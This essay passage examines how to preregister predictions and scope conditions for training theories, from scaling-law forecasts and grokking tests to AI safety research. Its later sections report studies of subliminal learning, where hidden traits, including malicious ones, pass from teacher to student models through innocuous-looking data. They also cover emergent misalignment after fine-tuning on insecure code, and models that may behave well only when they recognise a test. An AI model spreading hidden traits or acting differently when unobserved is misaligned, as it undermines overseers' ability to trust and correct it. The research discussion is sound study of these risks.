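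The *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes this as predicting models "300x larger", but the factor of 300 refers to compute. If parameters and data grow at the same rate, a model trained with 300 times the compute is about 17 times larger.

Loss changes slowly with scale, so a small percentage error can make a prediction look better than it is. The refitted version of Hoffmann and colleagues' law gives a rough estimate of the improvement to be predicted. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it predicts that increasing compute 300-fold to Delphi's level lowers the loss from about 2.41 to 2.03. An error of 0.2 per cent is only about 1 per cent of that improvement, which is very good.

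The law's scope was a fixed recipe that turned any compute budget into a full set of training instructions. Each run spent its first 10 per cent warming up and its last 20 per cent lowering the learning rate to zero. Kaplan and colleagues, by contrast, had given every model the same long warm-up. Marin's recipe also multiplied the learning rate by a factor that depended on T, the number of training tokens:

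factor = (2.5 billion / T)^0.3

The factor is about 0.74 for a small model trained on 7 billion tokens and about 0.19 for the largest run, which Marin trained on 628 billion tokens. The optimiser kept the norm of each main weight matrix at its starting value, so the recipe didn't need weight decay, and nobody could blame that setting if the forecast failed.

The recipe is for compute-optimal training, not for small models that developers train on far more data to make them cheaper to run. Anyone can check whether a run is within this scope before it starts by comparing the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. Marin also held out runs at two intermediate budgets and trained those models with several seeds, so the evidence doesn't depend entirely on one large run.

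A forecast still depends on which small runs go into the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about further training of the Delphi models, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs. As they do, the forecasts for held-out runs get worse, and the fit eventually collapses. A record should therefore list the runs used in the forecast, so that the forecaster cannot choose them later.

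Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model had no such recipe. Hall recalls that the team chose its settings without much testing and started the run. According to Marin, the loss kept spiking during the first 80,000 steps and several fixes failed, until the team moved the model to a design with an extra normalisation step. Near the end, the team also found that GSM8K benchmark questions had got into the training data. Because the design changed partway through, there was no finished run that could have tested a forecast for the original design.

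### Forecasts for runs that change

In spring 2026, Marin registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a larger mixture-of-experts model, which used only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the run beat the forecast, and Hall gives the error as less than 1 per cent. A lower loss means a better model, but in a test of the law, a loss below the forecast is as much an error as one above it.

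One per cent of 2.252 is about 0.02, roughly the difference in loss between the two models in the earlier example, one sized by Kaplan's rule and the other by Hoffmann's. The forecast was accurate enough for planning a run, but an error of that size could hide a poor choice of model size.

Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that a second mixture-of-experts run also finished within 1 per cent of its target, although the team changed its data and lengthened its context partway through. Dial, who led the design of the next model, says that a registered forecast means something only if the team works on the forecast and uses a design that it trusts to scale predictably. This is sensible for a team with one chance at an expensive run. But Marin's successes therefore support a claim about carefully tested designs, and provide little evidence of how well scaling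 laws would predict the results of designs that the team had rejected.

The next model had 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. When Marin launched the run in August 2026, it published a forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources. The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the forecast as a "lower bound on performance" because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. By the time the run finished on 5 November, the team had updated the data mixture, moved to a second phase of the mixture and lengthened the context twice.

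A forecast that works only as a lower bound rules out much less. A better score than expected can't count against the law, and if the score is worse, a defender can blame the changes. Marin could avoid both problems by also forecasting the loss just before the first change, when the original recipe still applies. The forecast would have to be for that point in the full-length run, because the learning rate would still be higher there than at the end of a shorter run.

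### Predictions about a maze-solving network

Researchers can also ask outsiders to make predictions. In March 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues did this in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, before they published their study of a network trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese had always been in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Turner and colleagues asked readers to give probabilities for what the team had found about the network's behaviour and internal workings. The team had also recorded its own predictions during the project.

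One question was how far the team could reduce the network's success at reaching the cheese by altering its activations, without reducing its visits to the corner by more than a quarter. A question like this has a definite answer, so people can't easily reinterpret their predictions afterwards.

Outsiders' predictions can also provide a number that the Bayesian calculations need, the chance that a test succeeds even if the theory is false. Defenders are badly placed to estimate it, but people who reject the theory can say how likely they thought the result was. But the maze predictions were about one network and did not state where else the findings should hold. The researchers also knew the answers when they wrote the questions, so they could have chosen questions that made their results look surprising.

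### A specimen record

The record below is for the claim that holding the weight norm higher delays grokking. It uses Truong and colleagues' clamp and is written for a laboratory that wants to check their result.

| Entry | What the laboratory records |
|---|---|
| Claim | Holding the weight norm higher makes a network grok later. |
| Scope condition | The weights set the size of the logits. To check, copy the network when the clamp begins and double every weight outside any normalisation step. The condition holds if the average size of the logits grows at least fourfold. |
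| Settings inside the scope | Modular addition with p = 71, training on 40 per cent of the inputs. The network has an embedding, one hidden ReLU layer and an output layer, with no offsets or normalisation. The loss is cross-entropy, and all arithmetic is 64-bit. |
| Settings outside the scope | The same, with LayerNorm just before the output layer. |
| Procedure | For each design, train five pilot networks without a clamp. Their average norm at 90 per cent test accuracy is the "usual" norm. In the test runs, start the clamp 200 steps after training accuracy reaches 99 per cent, and hold the norm at 1.00 or 1.15 times the usual value. |
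| Outcome | The first step at which test accuracy reaches 99 per cent, with a limit of 160,000 steps. |
| Seeds | Twelve new seeds for each design. Each seed is used at both norms, which gives 12 pairs. |
| Success and failure inside the scope | The claim succeeds if the median time at the higher norm is at least twice the median at the usual norm and at least 10 of the 12 pairs grok later at the higher norm. It fails if the ratio of the medians is below 1.5. Any other result is undecided. |
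| Prediction outside the scope | The ratio is below 1.5. If it is 2 or more, the scope condition is wrong. |
| Permitted exclusions | After a hardware crash, repeat the run with the same seed. Drop a pair if it has not reached 99 per cent training accuracy by step 10,000. Keep networks that never grok, and record their time as over 160,000. |
| If the condition is unmet | The runs do not test the claim. The laboratory reports this and does not switch to another measure of the condition. |
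| If the usual-norm networks rarely grok | If fewer than nine of the 12 grok inside the scope, the result is undecided. |

The laboratory should publish the record after the pilot runs and before the test runs, along with the code, the list of seeds, and the remaining settings, such as the layer widths and the learning rate.

The fourfold threshold follows from the network's design. Without normalisation, doubling the weights in all three layers multiplies the logits by eight. LayerNorm cancels the doubling in the first two layers, so the logits only double. The two designs therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

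The test requires the time to grok only to double, which allows for a weaker effect than the roughly threefold delay in Truong and colleagues' first network. If the norm made no difference, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that at least 10 of the 12 pairs would grok later at the higher norm. If the higher norm delays grokking in 95 per cent of pairs, the chance of meeting this part of the requirement is about 98 per cent.

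The group set a high step limit because it had once stopped its runs too early. It later found rounding errors, so it chose 64-bit arithmetic and a modest maximum norm to guard against them. The rule for dropping pairs can't favour either side, because the two networks in a pair are identical until the clamp begins.

The prediction for networks with LayerNorm could easily fail, since the norm seemed to matter for such a network in the group's May experiment. If the norm matters again, the claim about delay may be right and the scope condition wrong, and a judge can use the record to reach these two conclusions separately.

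This test can't show whether the norm itself matters or only the size of the logits. To find out, the laboratory could add a third group at the higher norm with Truong's temperature adjustment. That group would need its own prediction and threshold. The specimen requires 48 test runs and ten pilots, which is practical for networks this small.

A failure threshold is harder to set for a scaling law, because the target is usually one expensive run. Forecasters should base the threshold on the size of the errors in earlier extrapolations over a similar distance, rather than on the 95 per cent interval from their own fit. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* reports that, in a simulation modelled on the Pythia models, standard 95 per cent intervals had a joint coverage of only 61 per cent at scales beyond the fitted data. Part of this shortfall may come from counting several forecasts together, since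 three independent intervals that are each right 95 per cent of the time will all be right about 86 per cent of the time.

### Exploration and cheap runs

Much research on training is exploratory, and nobody can register a condition they haven't thought of yet, which is a reason to register late in a project, after exploration has produced a definite claim. Before launching the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial used the hardware as much as possible and looked through many plots by hand for anything unexpected. In one test, raising the learning rate of the weights that represent tokens by a fifth increased the largest spike in their gradient from about six times the median to about 60 times. In another, leaving out a term that limits the logits made the loss blow up when a model trained on far more data than usual. After these tests, the team changed how it trained the token weights, kept the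 limiting term, and registered the improved recipe.

A more serious problem is that small networks take so little compute to train that someone can run the experiment first and register the "prediction" afterwards. A time stamp can't reveal this. New seeds help only a little, because a large effect will usually appear with any seed. A better safeguard is to let a critic choose some of the settings after the record is public. In the specimen, the critic could pick the value of p and the width of the network from a range that the record allows. The defender could still try many combinations in advance, but if the claim holds at every setting the critic picks, it is probably true within that range. For the largest models, the expense of a run is also a safeguard. Marin was very unlikely to have secretly trained a 25-billion-parameter model before predicting its loss.

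Registering a prediction also doesn't make a bad theory good. Jeffares and van der Schaar could have preregistered that the number of prime-valued weights would rise with test accuracy in their set-up, and they would probably have been right. Registered reports offer some protection, because reviewers assess the reasons for a hypothesis before there are results that could sway them. With an ordinary preregistration, a judge still has to ask whether there is a good reason for the condition and whether rival theories predict the same result.

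### Changing plans and saving compute

A fixed plan could also waste compute on runs that have obviously gone wrong. Nobody should have kept the unstable 32-billion-parameter run going just to complete a registered test. In such cases, a team can change the run, record when and why, and treat the original forecast as untested from that point on.

A plan can also include rules for stopping early. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can forecast training runs from the runs' settings, code and first 20 per cent of their curves. They fixed their three main test sets with content hashes before evaluating any model. They also used forecasts from one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to choose a single run to continue from each group of pretraining runs that differed in a few settings. The chosen runs ended very close to the best final loss, and choosing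 them this way used 33.5 and 42.6 per cent less training budget than keeping the current leaders.

But none of the forecasters could reliably predict which runs would fail. A rule that stops unpromising runs would be especially risky in a study of grokking. For example, the recurrent network in the invented example would have looked hopeless after 20 per cent of its run. The specimen laboratory can safely stop a run that reaches 99 per cent test accuracy, because the laboratory has recorded the outcome by then.

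### Declaring constraints on generality

Researchers who haven't preregistered anything can still state their scope before someone else runs the next experiment. In *Constraints on Generality* (2017), the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper should say which populations of people, situations and materials its authors expect the findings to apply to, and why. They argued that readers tend to assume the broadest possible claim when a paper doesn't say this. A stated scope also lets other researchers choose a fair replication or deliberately test the limits.

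A scope statement for a theory of training would list the kinds of network, data and optimiser the theory is meant to cover. It should also name cases that the authors expect to behave differently and cases they are unsure about. Authors might respond by claiming very little, but readers could at least see how small the claim was.

Stating the scope before the run might have shortened the dispute about the information bottleneck theory. If Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had been required to name the networks they expected to show compression, they would probably have had to decide in 2017 whether to include those with ReLU.

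## Relying on a repaired theory in AI safety

Developers often have to choose safeguards for an AI model while researchers are still arguing about a theory's scope. Deciding whether to act on a theory is different from deciding whether to believe it, because the decision to act also depends on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be.

Suppose that a safeguard costs 1 and fully prevents a harm that would cost 20. With p for the probability of the harm without the safeguard, the safeguard is worth its cost if:

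20 × p > 1, so p > 0.05

The safeguard is justified if a theory that predicts the harm has more than a 5 per cent chance of being true. Developers should drop it only if they are more than 95 per cent sure of a theory that rules the harm out. The 95 per cent threshold assumes the worst case, in which the harm is certain if that theory is false.

The theory about shrinking weights ended with a probability of 0.88 after a successful test and 0.17 after a failed one. A reassuring theory with a probability of 0.88 doesn't justify dropping the safeguard, because the remaining 0.12 multiplied by a loss of 20 gives an expected loss of 2.4. A warning with a probability of 0.17 still justifies the precaution, because the expected loss without it is 3.4. The 2.4 figure assumes that the harm is certain if the reassuring theory is false. If the chance of harm in that case is less than about 42 per cent,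 dropping the safeguard becomes reasonable.

The low threshold for warnings doesn't require developers to guard against every danger someone can describe. The costs of safeguards add up, and a warning with no evidence or plausible mechanism behind it may be far less than 5 per cent likely to be right.

People tend to read a scope condition both as a warning about cases where the condition holds and as a reassurance about cases where it doesn't. Someone who drops a safeguard because condition C is false is relying on the further claim that the harm occurs only if C holds, and they need to be about 95 per cent sure of that claim.

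### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a worrying effect, which they called subliminal learning, that came with a condition of this kind. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers alone. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Bad behaviour could spread the same way. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that students of teachers that seemed malicious gave more unethical and dangerous answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

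The condition was that teacher and student had to come from the same base model, the trained model that developers fine-tune into different versions. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe it as a result about the student's first step. Let w₀ be the weights that both models start from, and d the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. If d is small, it changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where J lists how fast each output changes with each weight at w₀. A student that also starts at w₀ and takes one gradient step towards those outputs changes its weights by:

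step = η × JᵀJd

Multiplying this step by d shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

d · step = η × |Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the step can't go against the teacher's change. It goes partly in the same direction unless the change has no effect on the outputs the student copies. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different too, and the algebra no longer guarantees anything about the step's direction.

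Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the owl experiment described above, because that teacher got its trait from a prompt and its weights never changed. A small image classifier fits the theorem better. The teacher learns to recognise MNIST digits, while the student sees only random noise and learns to copy some of the teacher's extra outputs, which have no assigned meaning. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student with the teacher's starting weights recognised 75 per cent of digits, while one with different starting weights recognised 9.5 per cent, which is about chance.

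The theorem also covers only one small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, found that in this kind of classifier, copying the extra outputs pushed the student weakly towards the teacher's trait throughout training. Zhang and Chen found that transfer weakened once the teacher had moved far from the starting weights, as expected if the theorem's approximation became less accurate.

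For language models, the evidence came from failed transfers. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that the effect disappeared when researchers used the same data to train a Qwen2.5 student, and that even closely related models did not always pick up the trait. It isn't clear whether Cloud and colleagues thought of the condition before or after these failures. Scientific American describes the theorem as strengthening the experimental findings, which fits either order. The order matters less than usual because the condition is supported by a derivation and later groups have tested it on new networks.

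### Where the boundary has moved

Two papers suggest that a shared base model is not enough to produce the effect in language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) and Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) both found that the effect vanished when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. It appeared with LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The best LoRA rank, a measure of the add-on's size, varied with the trait. It was 8 for transferring a liking for cats and 64 for a liking for eagles.

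The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the model mentioned wolves in 98 per cent of its answers about favourite animals, compared with fewer than 1 per cent with Qwen's usual prompt.

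Blank and colleagues could partly predict which traits would transfer. They proposed that a prompt such as "you love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. For 16 animals, they added the corresponding vector to the untuned model and measured how often it named the animal. This frequency correlated with later transfer at about 0.75, and the four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer. This is a good scope condition because it comes from a proposed mechanism and anyone with access to the model's activations can check it before training a student.

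Other results suggest that a shared base model isn't always necessary. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *subliminal learning across models*, transferred a liking for subjects such as New York City and Stalin from a Gemma model to Qwen and OLMo models through ordinary-looking text, even after heavy filtering. They acknowledged that the text still had faint associations with its subject, so the transfer was not strictly subliminal. One reader wanted to keep the name "subliminal learning" for effects that don't transfer across models. That usage would make the shared-base condition true by definition, just as Euler's formula is true by definition for Eulerian polyhedra. It reflects a real distinction between associations found in ordinary language and ones that exist only inside a particular model, but a developer worried about bad training data needs protection from both.

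Preference data, in which each example marks one of two answers as better, may also behave differently from lists of numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that hidden effects in selected preference data transfer to different student models. A more direct test, described in *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, used one small architecture trained from five random seeds. Students did not clearly learn better from a teacher with the same seed. The test covered only one trait, but it also used preference data, and its result agrees with the first paper's. Testing both kinds of data on the same models would show whether the type of data really explains the difference.

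*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) still states that subliminal learning requires a shared base model, without mentioning exceptions. A developer could reasonably take extra care when teacher and student share a base model, but the exceptions make different base models a poor reason to drop other checks.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found by accident that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated prompts. At first no theory explained this effect, known as emergent misalignment, so researchers proposed conditions for it while they were still finding out how widely it occurred.

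The rates vary widely, partly because of how people measure them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that most studies reuse the original evaluation, whose results are sensitive to its small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds. They tested eight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. An apparent difference in scope between two models may therefore come from how it was measured.

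One natural condition is that the training data must contain something harmful. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports tests with data that was merely odd. It found that 5.9 per cent of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after fine-tuning on scatological preferences. An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent with misaligned code. The models and set-ups differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the datasets, but they undermine the idea that data is safe if it contains nothing malicious.

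Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested two more conditions. They changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, and misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. They also tested the claim that models trained on different harmful datasets acquire nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. The directions were similar for datasets written as advice or chat. For one model, though, the directions from medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model behave worse, so a developer who had relied on the shared direction as a safeguard would have done harm.

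Their own proposal is that misbehaviour spreads mainly to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, a prompt's distance from the training data, measured before fine-tuning, had an average correlation of −0.73 with how badly the fine-tuned model answered. That is a strong result for a condition that people can check in advance, though the average uses the best layer in each model. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which might explain part of the pattern. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict its later behaviour.

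Claims about recovery need the same scrutiny. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an initial result in which a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. Most of this apparent reversal came from differences in response length. With the lengths evened out, the models could be made misaligned again and then realigned, over repeated cycles.

### Conditions that postpone the test

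When a predicted effect doesn't appear, some defenders of the theory say that it appears only in more capable models. They may be right, and it would be reckless to dismiss every such warning until those models exist. But "more capable" is as vague as "large enough" until the defenders say how capable a model has to be.

Suppose a theory implies that a dangerous behaviour will first appear in one of the next ten generations of models, each equally likely. A judge gives the theory a probability of 0.5 and assumes that the behaviour will never appear if the theory is false.

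| Generations so far without the behaviour | Probability of the theory | Probability that the next generation shows it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

After each harmless generation, the judge should believe the theory less but take more care with the next generation, because fewer generations remain in which the behaviour could appear. This reasoning holds only if the theory's defenders keep to ten generations. If they add another whenever nothing happens, the theory loses no probability, and developers have no figure to compare with the 5 per cent threshold.

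### The value misspecification dispute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation known for arguing that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI's researchers should now think the problem somewhat easier, because GPT-4 usually did what people meant. On Barnett's reading, they had expected it to be hard both to specify what people value in a form a machine could use and to make the machine care about it. GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad nearly as well as an ordinary person, and anyone could read its answers. Barnett took this as evidence that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had thought. Barnett explicitly did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them.

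Barnett supported this reading with older texts. In 2016, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. The broom floods a room because its instructions leave out most of what Mickey wants.

MIRI's researchers have replied that the hard part was always making an AI care about people's values. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, written years before GPT-4, had already stated that it was not enough for a system to be clever enough to work out the intended goals, and that developers must also deliberately build it to pursue them. GPT-4's sensible answers hardly test that claim, since a system that understood people's values without sharing them could give the same answers. Rob Bensinger of MIRI did concede that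 he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so good at language so early.

The older texts support each side on a different claim. Barnett is right that MIRI had listed specification as a serious difficulty, and GPT-4 is evidence that it is not one, at least up to the level of ordinary human judgement. MIRI's researchers are right that the claim about caring came first and remained open. GPT-4 somewhat weakened their overall case but did not refute it. A year later, Barnett admitted that careless wording had led people to misread the post. He restated its main point more narrowly, saying that language models generally carry out instructions as people intend, whereas many in the field had expected a general AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its extreme.

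A defender could also rescue the claim about specification by saying that values specified well enough for GPT-4 would fail in a much more powerful system, which would search harder for loopholes. This argument has some basis, since people had long written about how a strong optimiser finds extreme cases that technically satisfy a goal. But it postpones the test, so the defender should also make some predictions about models that researchers can study sooner.

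For instance, researchers could train a model to produce plans that another model rates highly, and have people rate the same plans. If stronger optimisation exposes flaws in the specification, the two sets of ratings should diverge as training continues. The theory's defender should say how far they will diverge, at what level of capability, and what result would count against the theory. To test the claim about caring, researchers could compare what a model calls right with what it does when it has reason to think nobody is checking. If the gap between the two kept narrowing over several generations of models, researchers should consider the theory less likely.

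Some theories imply that there will be no early signs, perhaps because a capable model would recognise a test and behave well. Good behaviour is then weak evidence against the theory, and its defenders should name something else that would count against it, such as a finding about the model's internal workings. If they can't, the theory's probability will depend almost entirely on the argument for its mechanism, however many models researchers test.

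### Reassurance has to meet the same standard

People who dismiss a worrying result because the experiment was artificial are proposing a scope condition too. They should say which artificial feature produced the result, and somebody should then change that feature.

Researchers have done this for subliminal learning. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the training data still contained meaningful references to the teachers' traits. Cloud answered that even the model that produced the numbers couldn't do better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait. The effect also doesn't depend on meaningless data such as lists of numbers. Gisler and colleagues had teachers paraphrase ordinary sentences, and checked that the meaning stayed the same. A dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points,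 and by 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. Only two of the five animals showed strong transfer.

Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is a fragile LoRA artefact is more specific, and Blank and colleagues' experiments support it. But it is only limited reassurance, because many developers use LoRA. Negative results can also depend on the set-up. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that students based on the 8-billion-parameter version named the teacher's animal almost every time. A developer who had read only the first study might have dropped a safeguard that, given the second, was necessary.

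### Before carrying a theory to a new model

Suppose a developer wants to skip some checks on a new model because, according to a repaired theory, subliminal learning can't occur when the developer fine-tunes all the weights. The developer first needs a way to find out whether that condition holds. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning method, so customers can't tell whether the theory applies to their models. If nobody can measure the condition in the new model, the theory gives no reason to skip a check.

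If the condition is measurable, the developer should measure it in the new model, because a result from an older model may not carry over. Any remaining doubt about the condition makes the reassurance less likely to apply. If the theory has a 0.88 chance of being right and the condition independently has a 0.9 chance of holding, the developer can be only about 79 per cent sure of being safe on these grounds. A small trial run can help if it resembles the intended use. The wolf experiment shows how a test with one system prompt could miss a trait that appears with another.

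Conditions can also stop holding after release. A customer may fine-tune the model again with LoRA, or a team may reuse it in another system. Amjith and colleagues fine-tuned student language models on lists of numbers from teacher models with a preference for cats, then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator produced more images of cats, although nobody had trained it on the numbers. Someone therefore has to keep checking that the condition holds and know which safeguard to restore if it fails. Amjith and colleagues also developed a way to identify a hidden trait from the change in a student's weights. It worked for nearly every student they tested, including those whose traits did not show up in the images. The developer could use this method for monitoring, but a customer who reaches the model only through an online service could not, because it requires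 access to the weights.
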